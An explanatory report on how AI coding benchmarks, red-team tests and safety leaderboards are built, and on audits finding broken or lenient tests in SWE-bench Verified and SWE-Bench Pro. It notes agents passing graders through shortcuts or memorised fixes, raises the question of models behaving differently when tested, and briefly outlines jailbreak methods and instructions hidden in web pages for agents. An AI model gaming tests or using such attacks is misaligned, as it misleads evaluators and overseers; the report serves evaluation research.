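# What coding benchmarks, red-team scores and safety leaderboards do and do not show about AI models

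## How the scores are made

People compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, and buyers consult them when they choose one. Laboratories also use them to track the risks their models pose. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents a coding benchmark that the company helped build for this purpose, because its risk policy, the Preparedness Framework, counted the ability to finish software work unaided as a key component of "medium" risk from a model's autonomy.

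Most public comparisons of AI models use a few kinds of score. Coding and agent benchmarks measure how many tasks a system completes. An agent is a model that acts by using tools in a loop instead of only answering. Red-team tests measure how often deliberate attacks get a model to misbehave. Safety leaderboards combine many results into a ranking.

For each kind of score, somebody has to choose the tasks, the environment in which the system works, and the scaffold (also called a harness), which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Somebody also has to choose a grader, which decides whether each task was done, and a rule for combining hundreds of verdicts into one number.

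*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a test run by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit. The test had 731 programming tasks, each in its own container, a sealed-off miniature computer that the evaluator builds from a stored image and deletes afterwards. Each container had 8 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. The scaffold, Terminus-2, gave the model a command line and no special tools. The model had 100 minutes per task. Automated tests graded the result, and the published score was the percentage of tasks solved.

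Evaluators could make any of these choices differently. CAIS used one scaffold for all models, whereas *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, each a product of the model's own developer. Set-ups also change over time, so Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page carries version numbers. In February 2026 the research group overhauled its scaffold, environments and token limits (caps on how much text a model may process), then re-evaluated key models.

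### One task from start to finish

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench, the best-known coding benchmark, from public records on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and their history. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature opens an issue. A programmer with a solution submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. SWE-bench makes its tasks from these records. The system gets the issue and the code from before the pull request, and has to produce a change that works.

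One of these questions is labeled django__django-11099. Django is a popular framework for building websites in Python, and 11099 is the number of the pull request that fixed a username bug in March 2019. Grosse reported to Django's developers, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, that Django accepted usernames ending in an invisible line break, although it was meant to allow only letters, digits and a few punctuation marks.

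The cause was a single character, which appeared in two places. Django checked usernames with two small pieces of code, one for plain English letters (ASCII) and one for letters of any script (Unicode). Both compared the name with the same pattern:

```
regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
```

In this notation, `^` marks the start of the text and `$` marks the end. The square brackets list the permitted characters, with `\w` standing for letters, digits and the underscore, and the `+` after them allows one or more of those characters. In Python, however, `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the text, so "joe" followed by a line break is accepted. Grosse proposed replacing `^` and `$` with `\A` and `\Z`, which match only at the very start and very end of the text.

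That report is the issue text. The system being tested receives all of it, along with the repository as it stood before the fix. In this case, the text practically contains the answer. Brand and Denain (2025) note in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that suggested fixes are not uncommon in the benchmark, and consider them a normal feature of good bug reports.

The human solution, or gold patch, changed two lines in one file:

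```
regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

It differs a little from what Grosse asked for. The programmer who wrote it confirmed that `^` and `\A` behave identically in this code, put `^` back, and changed only the ending. Django 4.2 still had the pattern in that form.

SWE-bench grades a system's patch by running tests, because comparing it with the gold patch letter by letter would fail correct solutions that were written differently. A test is a short program that calls the code and reports an error if the result is wrong. Large projects have thousands of them. The pull request for this bug also changed two tests. Debian's copy of *test_validators.py* from an older version of Django has lists of usernames that the check must refuse, such as "o'connell", which contains an apostrophe. In Debian's copy from after the fix, each list has one more entry, the word "trailingnewline" followed by a line break.

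These two tests fail on the old code, because the faulty pattern lets the new entry through, and pass with the gold patch. SWE-bench calls such tests fail-to-pass and uses them as evidence that a patch fixes the bug. A copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists three of them for this task: the ASCII test, the Unicode test and, oddly, a test of the help text for a password rule.

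The second group, pass-to-pass, consists of tests that passed before the fix and must still pass after it. For this task, they include one that checks that Django accepts an eight-character password and rejects a seven-character one, and another that checks that it rejects a password made only of digits. They are meant to catch a patch that fixes username handling but breaks password checks.

The system sees neither group of tests. It reads the issue, edits the code and stops. The evaluator then applies the system's patch to the original repository and runs both groups. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) describes what one agent did with this bug. It found the two patterns, changed both to the version with `\A` and `\Z` that Grosse had suggested, and wrote a short script to confirm that a name ending in a line break was now refused. It did not run Django's existing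 tests. Its patch is written differently from the gold patch, but the username tests depend only on what the check returns for each name, so both patches get the same result.

A patch that corrected the ASCII check and forgot the Unicode one would score zero, because SWE-bench gives no partial credit. A task counts as resolved if the patch applies cleanly and every test in both groups passes. The headline number, the resolve rate, is then:

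resolve rate = 100 × (number of tasks resolved) ÷ (number of tasks attempted)

On a benchmark of 500 tasks, each task is worth 0.2 percentage points. When Jimenez and colleagues published SWE-bench, the best model they tested, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of 2,294 tasks, or about 45. Evaluators often write "pass@1" beside a resolve rate, meaning the system had one try at each task.

That figure is low partly because the first scaffold did so little. SWE-bench repositories average 438,000 lines of code, far more than the models of 2023 could read at once. A keyword search therefore picked out files that resembled the issue text, and the model wrote its patch from those without running any code. Later scaffolds let the model explore the repository. SWE-agent, which Brand and Denain describe, has a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time, a search tool, and an editor that checks the code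 for errors as the model changes it.

### SWE-bench, Verified and Pro

Jimenez and colleagues automated the search for tasks like the Django one because they needed thousands, too many to write by hand. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests, which suggested that the contributor had supplied a way to check the fix. Then they ran the tests before and after each change. They kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing and the software installed and ran without errors. That left 2,294 tasks. The average issue is 195 words long, and the average gold patch changes 33 lines in fewer than two files, so the Django task, with two changed lines, is at the small end.

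Nobody had checked whether each issue gave enough information to satisfy its tests until 2024, when OpenAI organised a check with the makers of SWE-bench. OpenAI hired 93 software developers who knew Python to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue description was too vague to be fair, and on whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 meant that the task should be removed. The strictest of the three ratings counted, so one developer's objection was enough to remove a task.

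This procedure removed 68.3% of the tasks the developers had reviewed. OpenAI kept as many of the long tasks as it could from the remainder, chose the rest at random, and published the resulting 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified. The developers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 tasks and more than an hour for only 45. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django, by Brand and Denain's count. The hidden tests used for grading and the formula for the resolve rate did not change.

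SWE-Bench Pro, made by the data company Scale AI, has longer tasks. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng and Da (2025) assembled 1,865 problems from 41 repositories, including business applications and developer tools. They aimed for work that might take a professional hours or days and involve several files. They split the problems into a public set, which anyone can download, and held-out and commercial sets, which Scale AI keeps private. Scale AI does publish results for the commercial set. When the benchmark came out, widely used models resolved less than 45% of the problems.

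A "SWE-Bench Pro score" in a model announcement generally refers to the public set of 731 tasks, which come from 11 repositories in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. The tasks give the system more information than a raw GitHub issue does. For each one, people wrote a problem statement, a list of requirements, and a description of any new interface, meaning the names and inputs that other code, including the hidden tests, will use to call the new code. In 2026 Dan and colleagues repaired many of the tasks and dropped others, leaving 642 in the current edition, V2.

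They also define a valid task as one whose tests pass every solution that satisfies the instruction and fail every solution that does not. Evaluators can't try every possible solution, so they run spot checks. The simplest is to submit the gold patch, which should pass, and an empty patch, which should fail. All 642 tasks in V2 pass this check.

### Grading what an agent leaves behind

Much of what people want from agents, such as setting up a server, cancelling an order or tidying a spreadsheet, does not produce a code patch. The natural way to grade such work is to check afterwards whether the computer or website is in the right state.

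Terminal-Bench, which researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute released in 2025, uses tests to score agents' work on the command line. Much as in SWE-bench, each task has a written instruction, a container, a reference solution and a set of tests, but the tests inspect the container as the agent left it, so the agent's method doesn't affect the score. One task is to configure a server so that files uploaded with git, a version-control tool, appear on a web page. The tests upload a file and then try to fetch the page.

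WebArena, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University (2023), has 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a discussion forum and a code-hosting site. Because the copies run on the evaluator's machines, an agent can place orders and delete posts without harming anyone. Some tasks are questions that can be answered from the site, and the grader compares the agent's reply with a reference answer. For tasks that change something, a small program queries the site to check, for instance, that an order exists and has the right address.

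OSWorld (2024) gives an agent 369 tasks on a simulated desktop computer with a browser, an office suite and other ordinary programs. The agent sees the screen and sends mouse movements and keystrokes. Before each task, a script puts the machine into a known starting state, for instance with a certain document open. When the agent stops, another script written for that task reads the relevant file or setting. If the task was to remove a shopping site's tracking data from the browser, the script checks whether any of that site's cookies remain.

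A patch is text, so an evaluator can copy it and test it elsewhere. Dan and colleagues save the agent's changes, apply them to a fresh copy of the task's container, and run the tests there. A configured server or a cancelled order is harder to copy, so a grader that checks final states usually has to read the same machine the agent has been working on.

The arithmetic is the familiar one. Terminal-Bench, WebArena and OSWorld all report a success rate, the share of tasks whose final state passed.

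### Red-team tests

In a red-team test, the evaluator plays an adversary who tries to get the model to do things it should not do. The evaluator typically asks a chatbot for harmful content, such as a recipe for a nerve agent or a fraudulent email to a pensioner. With an AI agent, the evaluator may try to induce harmful actions, such as forwarding a user's private files to a stranger.

Asking directly rarely works on a current model, so testers then try an attack. One kind is a jailbreak, a technique for getting help that the model's safeguards are supposed to block. The attacker might put the request inside a story, translate it into a rare language, or work up to it in harmless-looking steps over a long conversation. Against agents, attackers often hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read while working. People can write the attacks, or another model can generate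 them and adjust them after each refusal.

After the model responds to an attack, a judge decides whether the attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule (such as a search for refusal phrases) or another model with written instructions. Hidden tests play the same role in SWE-bench, but judging an attack requires interpreting free text, and a reply can partly refuse, or comply without being useful. The usual summary is the attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved under stated rules for attempts and judging.

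*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test that works like automated red-teaming, except that the attacker tries to draw out memorised code instead of a dangerous response. OpenAI was looking for signs that models had seen the benchmark's tasks in training. The attacker, GPT-5, was given each task's description, gold patch and tests. Its targets were three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each task it had 15 turns to draw out details that the target should not have known, and it could change its approach after every reply. A judge model labelled each response on a scale from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, a second judge checked that the attacker had not given the answer away, and people then reviewed those cases by hand.

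### Leaderboards

A leaderboard is a table that ranks systems by score. The simplest kind covers one benchmark. Dan and colleagues list eleven systems on SWE-Bench Pro V2, and each row names a model, a setting for how much reasoning it may do, and a scaffold. Claude Opus 5 is first with 99.4%, and Claude Fable 5.1 is second with 99.1%, a gap of two tasks out of 642. They also give a 95% interval for each score, 98.4 to 99.8 for Opus 5 and 98.0 to 99.6 for Fable 5.1. The interval allows for chance in which tasks were included, since the scores would have been slightly different on 642 other tasks of the same sort.

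Safety leaderboards generally combine several tests into one score. The publisher has to convert the results so that higher is always better, since a high refusal rate is good and a high attack success rate is bad, and give each test a weight. Suppose model A refuses 98% of plainly harmful requests and 30% of attacks on it succeed, while model B refuses 90% and 14% of attacks succeed. Subtracting the attack success rates from 100 gives 70 for A and 86 for B. With equal weights, A averages 84 and B averages 88, so B ranks first. If the publisher gives the refusal test three times the weight, A scores 91 and B scores 89, so A ranks first.

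Some leaderboards score models by votes instead of by right answers. Visitors to a website see replies to the same prompt from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model then converts thousands of votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players from their wins and losses.

### Reliability and construct validity

One way to judge any of these scores is by its reliability, the degree to which repeating a measurement on the same thing gives the same result. A kitchen scale that shows 500 grams for a bag of flour, and 500 again a minute later, is reliable. If it shows 500, then 430, then 560, it is unreliable, and no single reading deserves much trust.

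AI scores can vary between runs because a model's output usually has some randomness in it. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and the model did not consistently solve 138 of them. When a system solves a task in one run and fails it in the next, its resolve rate changes even though the system is the same. Graders can vary too. A model acting as a judge may give different verdicts on the same reply. Human reviewers disagree or miss things, which is why OpenAI had three developers look at every task.

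Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is said to measure. The written exam for a driving licence, for example, adequately measures whether a learner knows the rules of the road. It is a poor measure of their ability to merge onto a motorway in the rain, however reliable the marks, so most countries also require a practical test. The same score can therefore be valid for one claim and not for another. A resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified can be used to claim that a system fixes small, clearly described bugs in well-known Python projects, or to make the much wider claim that it is a good software engineer.

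## Three views of how far to trust a score

People who use these scores disagree about how much they can conclude from them. The disagreement sharpened in February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped build, and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but in July it audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026).

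Some people think that public benchmarks, despite their faults, are the best measure everyone can share. Others want to see an audit before they believe a score. A third group would rather rely on private tasks, expert reviewers and records of how models do in actual use. Few people hold any of these views without qualification.

### Public scores as a shared yardstick

A public benchmark lets outsiders check what a laboratory says about its own models. Anyone can download the tasks, tests and grading code, and anyone who can pay for the computing can rerun them. For example, to validate its set-up for SWE-Bench Pro, CAIS ran GPT-5.4 in Codex and reproduced the numbers OpenAI had reported.

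A flawed benchmark can still show large differences. On the public set of SWE-Bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, by OpenAI's count. Tasks that no system can pass lower every score, so they may hide a gap of two points, but they can't produce a rise of 57. Epoch AI considers most tasks in SWE-bench Verified fairly simple and rates the risk of contamination (that models have already seen the tasks or answers) as high. It still concludes that the benchmark tests real skills that coding tools such as Cursor and Claude Code require.

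Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, defended the benchmark in an April 2026 Hacker News discussion titled *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. He agreed that Verified was saturated, meaning that the best systems scored too close to the ceiling for the benchmark to separate them. The top score was then 93.9%, but he wrote that any developer whose model scored lower still had room to improve. He added that two sister benchmarks, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Multimodal, were not saturated. He expects every benchmark to saturate eventually, which is why his team had already released successors.

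Another Hacker News commenter objected that OpenAI had complained about faulty tests and models that had seen the answers in training, not about saturation. Press (2026) addressed the complaint about training in a June post. He argued that if models could recite fixes that were already public, the first models to attempt a new benchmark would do well on it, but they score close to 0%. SWE-bench fits this pattern, since Claude 2 resolved fewer than 2% of its tasks even though the fixes were already on GitHub. This evidence applies to the first models to attempt a benchmark, and less to models trained after it became famous.

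Dan and colleagues make the fullest case for keeping a saturated benchmark. After repairing or removing 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, they found that the best systems solved about 99% of those that remained. They give four reasons why the result is still useful.

When the strongest systems fail fewer than 1% of correctly graded tasks, the benchmark is saturated, and a buyer knows that small differences in their scores are not differences in capability.

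Most systems in use are also not the strongest ones. Open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and smaller, cheaper models score from 87.2% to 97.5% on the full set, but from 52.9% to 88.2% on a subset of 51 hard tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash do about equally well on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solves 46 of the hard ones and Gemini 30. The spread on the hard tasks is wider partly because a task counted as hard only if at least two of five model families had failed it.

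Their third reason is that clean tasks allow fair comparisons on measures other than the pass rate. The model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (the units of text that models process) per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. That comparison would mean little if many of the tasks were impossible, because an agent can use any number of tokens on a task it can't pass. Finally, a company that sells a coding agent can run the whole set after each update. If the agent fails a task that all recent systems solve, something has probably broken.

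In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object to "retire-and-replace", their term for the habit of replacing a benchmark with a harder one as soon as scores bunch at the top. Their example is CORE-Bench, in which an agent gets the code and data behind a published scientific paper and must reproduce its results. On their corrected 39-task version, one agent scored 100% and the next four tied at 97.4%, so accuracy could no longer rank them.

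They then ran five agents five more times each and asked each one afterwards how confident it was. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1%, and their confidence distinguished successes from failures no better than guessing. Anyone deciding which of an agent's results to check by hand would want to know this, and the success rate alone doesn't show it.

Saturation also helped Nadgir and colleagues find errors in 15 of the benchmark's original tasks and exploitable shortcuts in 20. Most of these faults had been hard to see while agents were too weak to reach them. Retiring a benchmark as soon as it saturates would therefore take it out of use just when its faults are easiest to fix.

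### A score is worth what its audit is worth

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes a hypothetical engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a vendor's slides, concludes that the model can handle incoming bug reports, and reorganises a team around it. The director does not know that the model may have learned some of the answers in training, that some tests required things the task never mentioned, or that OpenAI has rejected the benchmark as a measure of the best models. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers which found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

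His remedy is a rule: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail should travel with the score wherever somebody quotes it, and it should contain:

- how people reviewed the benchmark by hand, and what they removed;
- which details the hidden tests require without the task stating them, such as the name of a function;
- what the publisher did to limit leakage of the answers;
- how much uncertainty remains;
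- a second score, wherever one part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest.

Ganhotra thinks OpenAI's two audits don't meet this standard because the company published its findings but not its verdict on each task. It estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken, but readers can't correct a model's score without knowing which ones.

Suppose a system passes 350 of 500 tasks, for a published score of 70%, and an audit finds 100 of the tasks broken. Its score on the 400 sound tasks could be higher or lower than 70%, depending on how many broken ones it passed. If it passed 20 of them, it solved 330 of the sound tasks, or 82.5%. If it passed 90, perhaps because their tests were too lenient or it had memorized the fixes, it solved only 260 of the sound tasks, or 65%.

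Developers already disclose a little. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.5 marks the SWE-Bench Pro score with an asterisk and a note about evidence of memorisation, and that Anthropic's page for Claude Opus 4.7 has a similar footnote. He takes this as a sign that the laboratories know about the problem but still use the numbers as headlines.

A reader who wants to do the auditing needs to know what to look for. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, supply a list of checks for tests of agents. They break the inference from a score to a skill into two links, and each link has to hold in both directions:

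has the skill ⇔ completes the task ⇔ passes the grader

They call the left-hand link task validity and the right-hand link outcome validity. Task validity fails if an agent without the skill can take a shortcut, or if the task is impossible even for an agent with the skill. Outcome validity fails if the grader passes bad work or rejects good work.

The checklist has ten checks for task validity. These include whether the evaluator clears all traces of the previous run, keeps the agent away from the answers, and has an automatic solver that proves the tasks can be done. The checks for outcome validity depend on the kind of grader. If the grader looks for a phrase in the reply, one check is whether an agent could pass by listing every possible answer. If it runs tests on code, one check is whether somebody has verified the tests. Another 13 checks cover reporting, because Zhu and colleagues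 accept that nobody can remove every flaw. The publisher should estimate how much the remaining flaws distort the scores, give measures of statistical significance, and report how a trivial agent scores.

That last check comes from experience. τ-bench tests customer-service agents, and some of its airline tasks are requests the agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. For those tasks, the grader passes the agent if the booking database is unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

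They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. They also used it to fix CVE-Bench, in which agents attack websites with known security holes. One kind of attack makes the site's database pause, and the grader counted it as successful if the word SLEEP appeared in the database's log, even if the database had not executed the command. That mistake alone inflated the success rate by 32.5 percentage points.

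A checklist score depends on how closely the person filling it in examines the benchmark. Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-bench Verified 4 out of 13 on reporting but full marks on all ten task checks, reasoning in part that the tasks came from real issues with real fixes and so were solvable. Seven months later, OpenAI had engineers review the tasks that its model often failed, and they found serious faults in more than half of them. Ganhotra's trail would include the results of that kind of review, which a yes or no can't convey.

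Some researchers now publish a self-assessment with their benchmark. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published machine-learning results, includes an appendix that assesses the benchmark against each part of the checklist. The main gap it reports is that no human researchers attempted the same tasks for comparison.

### Private tasks, expert review and results in use

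OpenAI drew two lessons from SWE-bench Verified. The first is that anything posted publicly may end up in training data, and scores can then rise without anybody noticing why. An audit can find broken tasks, but it can't make public answers secret again. The second lesson concerns automated tests, which should ideally accept every working solution, however it is written, and reject every shortcut. OpenAI needed several rounds of human review to find out how far the tests in Verified fell short of that.

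OpenAI presented another of its evaluations, GDPval, as the alternative. Experts in each field write the tasks privately, and trained reviewers grade each piece of work as a whole. OpenAI concedes that this takes a lot of resources but considers it increasingly necessary.

After auditing SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI put more of the blame on the issues and pull requests used to build the tasks. People write these for each other, often with a long discussion in between, so the description, the final code and the tests don't necessarily form a self-contained task. The tests are meant to check one particular change. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models.

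Mia Glaese, who leads research on evaluations at OpenAI, told Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, what she wants future tests to cover, including longer tasks, open-ended design decisions, code that is easy to maintain, and the effects of models in real use. Hidden tests were not designed to measure most of these. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked project maintainers to review agents' patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

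Nadgir and colleagues defend old benchmarks, but they also think that a benchmark can't show how much an agent helps the person using it. To measure this, they ran a small randomised experiment in which people reproduced the results of 20 papers with or without an agent. Those with an agent took less than half as long.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led from the University of Oxford, provides the broadest evidence that public scores are weak proxies. The researchers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, filtered them with keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts read the rest. That left 445 papers, each presenting a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. The experts recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring method, and its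 makers' conclusions.

Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. In the rest, a reader can't tell whether the top model was better or scored higher by chance. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. Most defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

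The review stops at 2024 and covers only conference papers, so it misses coding benchmarks that companies publish themselves, such as OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified. A single expert judged most of the papers. For the 46 papers that two experts read, their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for improving public benchmarks, and provide a checklist, rather than calling for people to abandon them. They also examine GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and judge it generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics, but they question interpreting its scores as a measure of logical reasoning in general. Such interpretations matter more when laws rely on benchmarks. In a short summary of the review, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) note that the EU AI Act calls for risk assessments based on "appropriate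 technical tools and benchmarks".

### Who can check a private test?

Private tests hide the answers from critics as well as from models. Ganhotra collected examples from three product launches in 2026. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", against 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no results for other companies' models and didn't describe the tasks or how they were vetted. On an internal coding evaluation, Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.7 only with its own previous model. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, led its announcement of Composer 2.5 with scores on its own CursorBench. Outsiders can't check any of these scores, and Ganhotra wants them to have the same audit trail as public ones.

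The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggested that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason for retiring Verified, because a contaminated benchmark can inflate rivals' scores, especially those of open-source models. A company that replaces a shared test with its own also gets to decide what counts as good work. Neither point makes OpenAI's criticisms of Verified wrong, and OpenAI published examples of the faults that anyone can look up.

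Defenders of private tests can answer that someone other than the laboratory can hold them. Scale AI, for example, holds the private part of SWE-Bench Pro and doesn't sell the leading models. Bean and colleagues recommend holding back some tasks from every benchmark. Buyers can also write their own tests, as one commenter in the Hacker News discussion advised. They then know exactly what is in the test, but others have little reason to believe the result.

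### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement comes down to questions that evidence can help to settle.

1. Do graders accept right answers and reject wrong ones? If repairs can fix most of the errors, the case for a shared yardstick gets stronger. If every new audit turns up more of them, an unaudited score is worth little.
2. Does a high score come from skill, from remembered answers or from a fooled grader? The case for private tasks rests heavily on this, and Press's argument about early scores is a direct reply to it.
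3. How much of a score belongs to the model, and how much to the scaffold and settings around it? A yardstick for models has to measure the model.
4. Does passing a benchmark predict useful work? A perfectly audited test could still fail here, which is why some people want expert review and results in use.
5. What does an attack success rate measure? Testers choose the attacks, the number of attempts and the judge, so two rates may not be comparable at all.
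6. What do safety leaderboards rank? Even a perfect audit of every test would leave open how much each one should count.
7. Do models behave in tests as they do in use? If a model can tell that it is being tested, keeping the tasks private may not help.
8. How much weight should buyers and regulators give the scores? A buyer can run a trial on its own work before signing a contract. A regulator has to apply one rule to many companies, and has to be able to defend it to all of them.

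## Whether graders accept right answers and reject wrong ones

A hidden test can lower a score by failing a patch that does what the issue asked, or raise it by passing a patch that does only part of it. These errors can partly cancel out, so a plausible resolve rate is no evidence that the individual verdicts are right. Over-strict tests are easiest to find among the tasks that good systems fail, and lenient tests among the tasks they pass, so auditors who check only failed tasks or only passed ones will mostly find one kind of error.

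### Correct work that fails

For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details that the task description had left open. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

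The task pylint-4551 has the first kind of fault. Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, comes with a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. The issue asks for the diagrams to show type hints, optional notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this wrote a helper function, `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by name, but the issue doesn't mention that name. A system that solves the problem with a differently named function gets an import error before any test in the file runs.

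In sympy-18199, the description covers only part of what the tests check. SymPy is a mathematics library, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder when divided by p. The described issue is that the function misses the answer zero when the remainder is zero. The original pull request fixed this and two other reported issues, and its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

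The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI chose, and comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500. OpenAI chose the 138 because a strong model had trouble with them, so they were bound to include a higher share of impossible tasks than the whole benchmark. Since o3 consistently solved the other 362, their tests accept some correct solutions, though they may reject others.

Even 16% is well above the 5% to 10% of tasks that Brand and Denain estimated were faulty in 2025. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best systems of the time had solved, inspected 40, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all the unsolved tasks gave about 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved gave 10%. They meant to be strict, and counted one task as faulty because its issue mentioned negative hours while the tests also covered negative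 minutes. OpenAI still found faults in 59% of its hard tasks, compared with their 35%. OpenAI had at least six reviewers per task, which probably explains some of the difference.

OpenAI described the 82 faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible". A system that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, but the top score by April 2026 was 93.9%, so the best system must have passed at least 50 or so. A model can sometimes guess a function name from a project's naming conventions. It may also remember the name from training, which is how OpenAI explained GPT-5.2's success on 31 nearly impossible tasks.

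In a broader audit in July 2026, OpenAI ran an automated filter over the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task inside its repository and a researcher made the final judgment, marking 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and they marked 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so neither count includes faults that the filter missed.

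The engineers and the agents differed most on lenient tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Before OpenAI retracted its recommendation, the ranking site Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

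### Incomplete work that passes

Lenient tests were the most common problem in an audit of 100 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks. A user of the forum LessWrong did the audit with Claude's help and published the results as *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, is to let people register with an invitation and no email address. Both of its tests supply an email address, so they never check the new feature. According to the post, this happened because the benchmark accepted any code change that also changed a test, even if the programmer had only adjusted an old test to fit the new code.

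The sample also included a task whose tests require a wrong answer. The programmers of Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, had mistakenly made its "is not one of" operator do the same as "is one of". The hidden test checks whether 3 is absent from a list that doesn't contain it, and expects the answer "false". Flipt's programmers later corrected the mistake, but the benchmark kept the old test. Someone who had audited the whole set wrote in the comments that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's higher figure of 30% also includes tasks with lenient tests.

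SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break another part of the project unnoticed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's tests on the passing patches from three coding agents. An average of 7.8% of these patches failed, and counting them as failures lowered the agents' resolve rates by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points.

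They then had a language model write extra tests to find differences in behavior between each passing patch and the gold patch. These tests found differences for 29.6% of the patches. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. From the 22, they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which would inflate resolve rates by about six points.

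One of the wrong patches was for another SymPy bug. The library rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but in a certain mode it was also rejecting ordinary points. The gold patch corrected the check. The agent's patch switched the check off in that mode, which let through imaginary points as well as ordinary ones. The benchmark's tests didn't include an imaginary point.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also used a language model to write extra tests, and two of the researchers reviewed each disagreement between a patch and the gold patch. They found 26 tasks in Verified with inadequate tests. Their example of the problem, from the original SWE-bench, is a task to make a curve-fitting function in the charting library seaborn handle missing data. The original test data has gaps in both columns, x and y. An IBM agent's patch removed the gaps from each column separately, which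 passed that test. When only x had a gap, the columns ended up with different lengths and the function stopped with an error.

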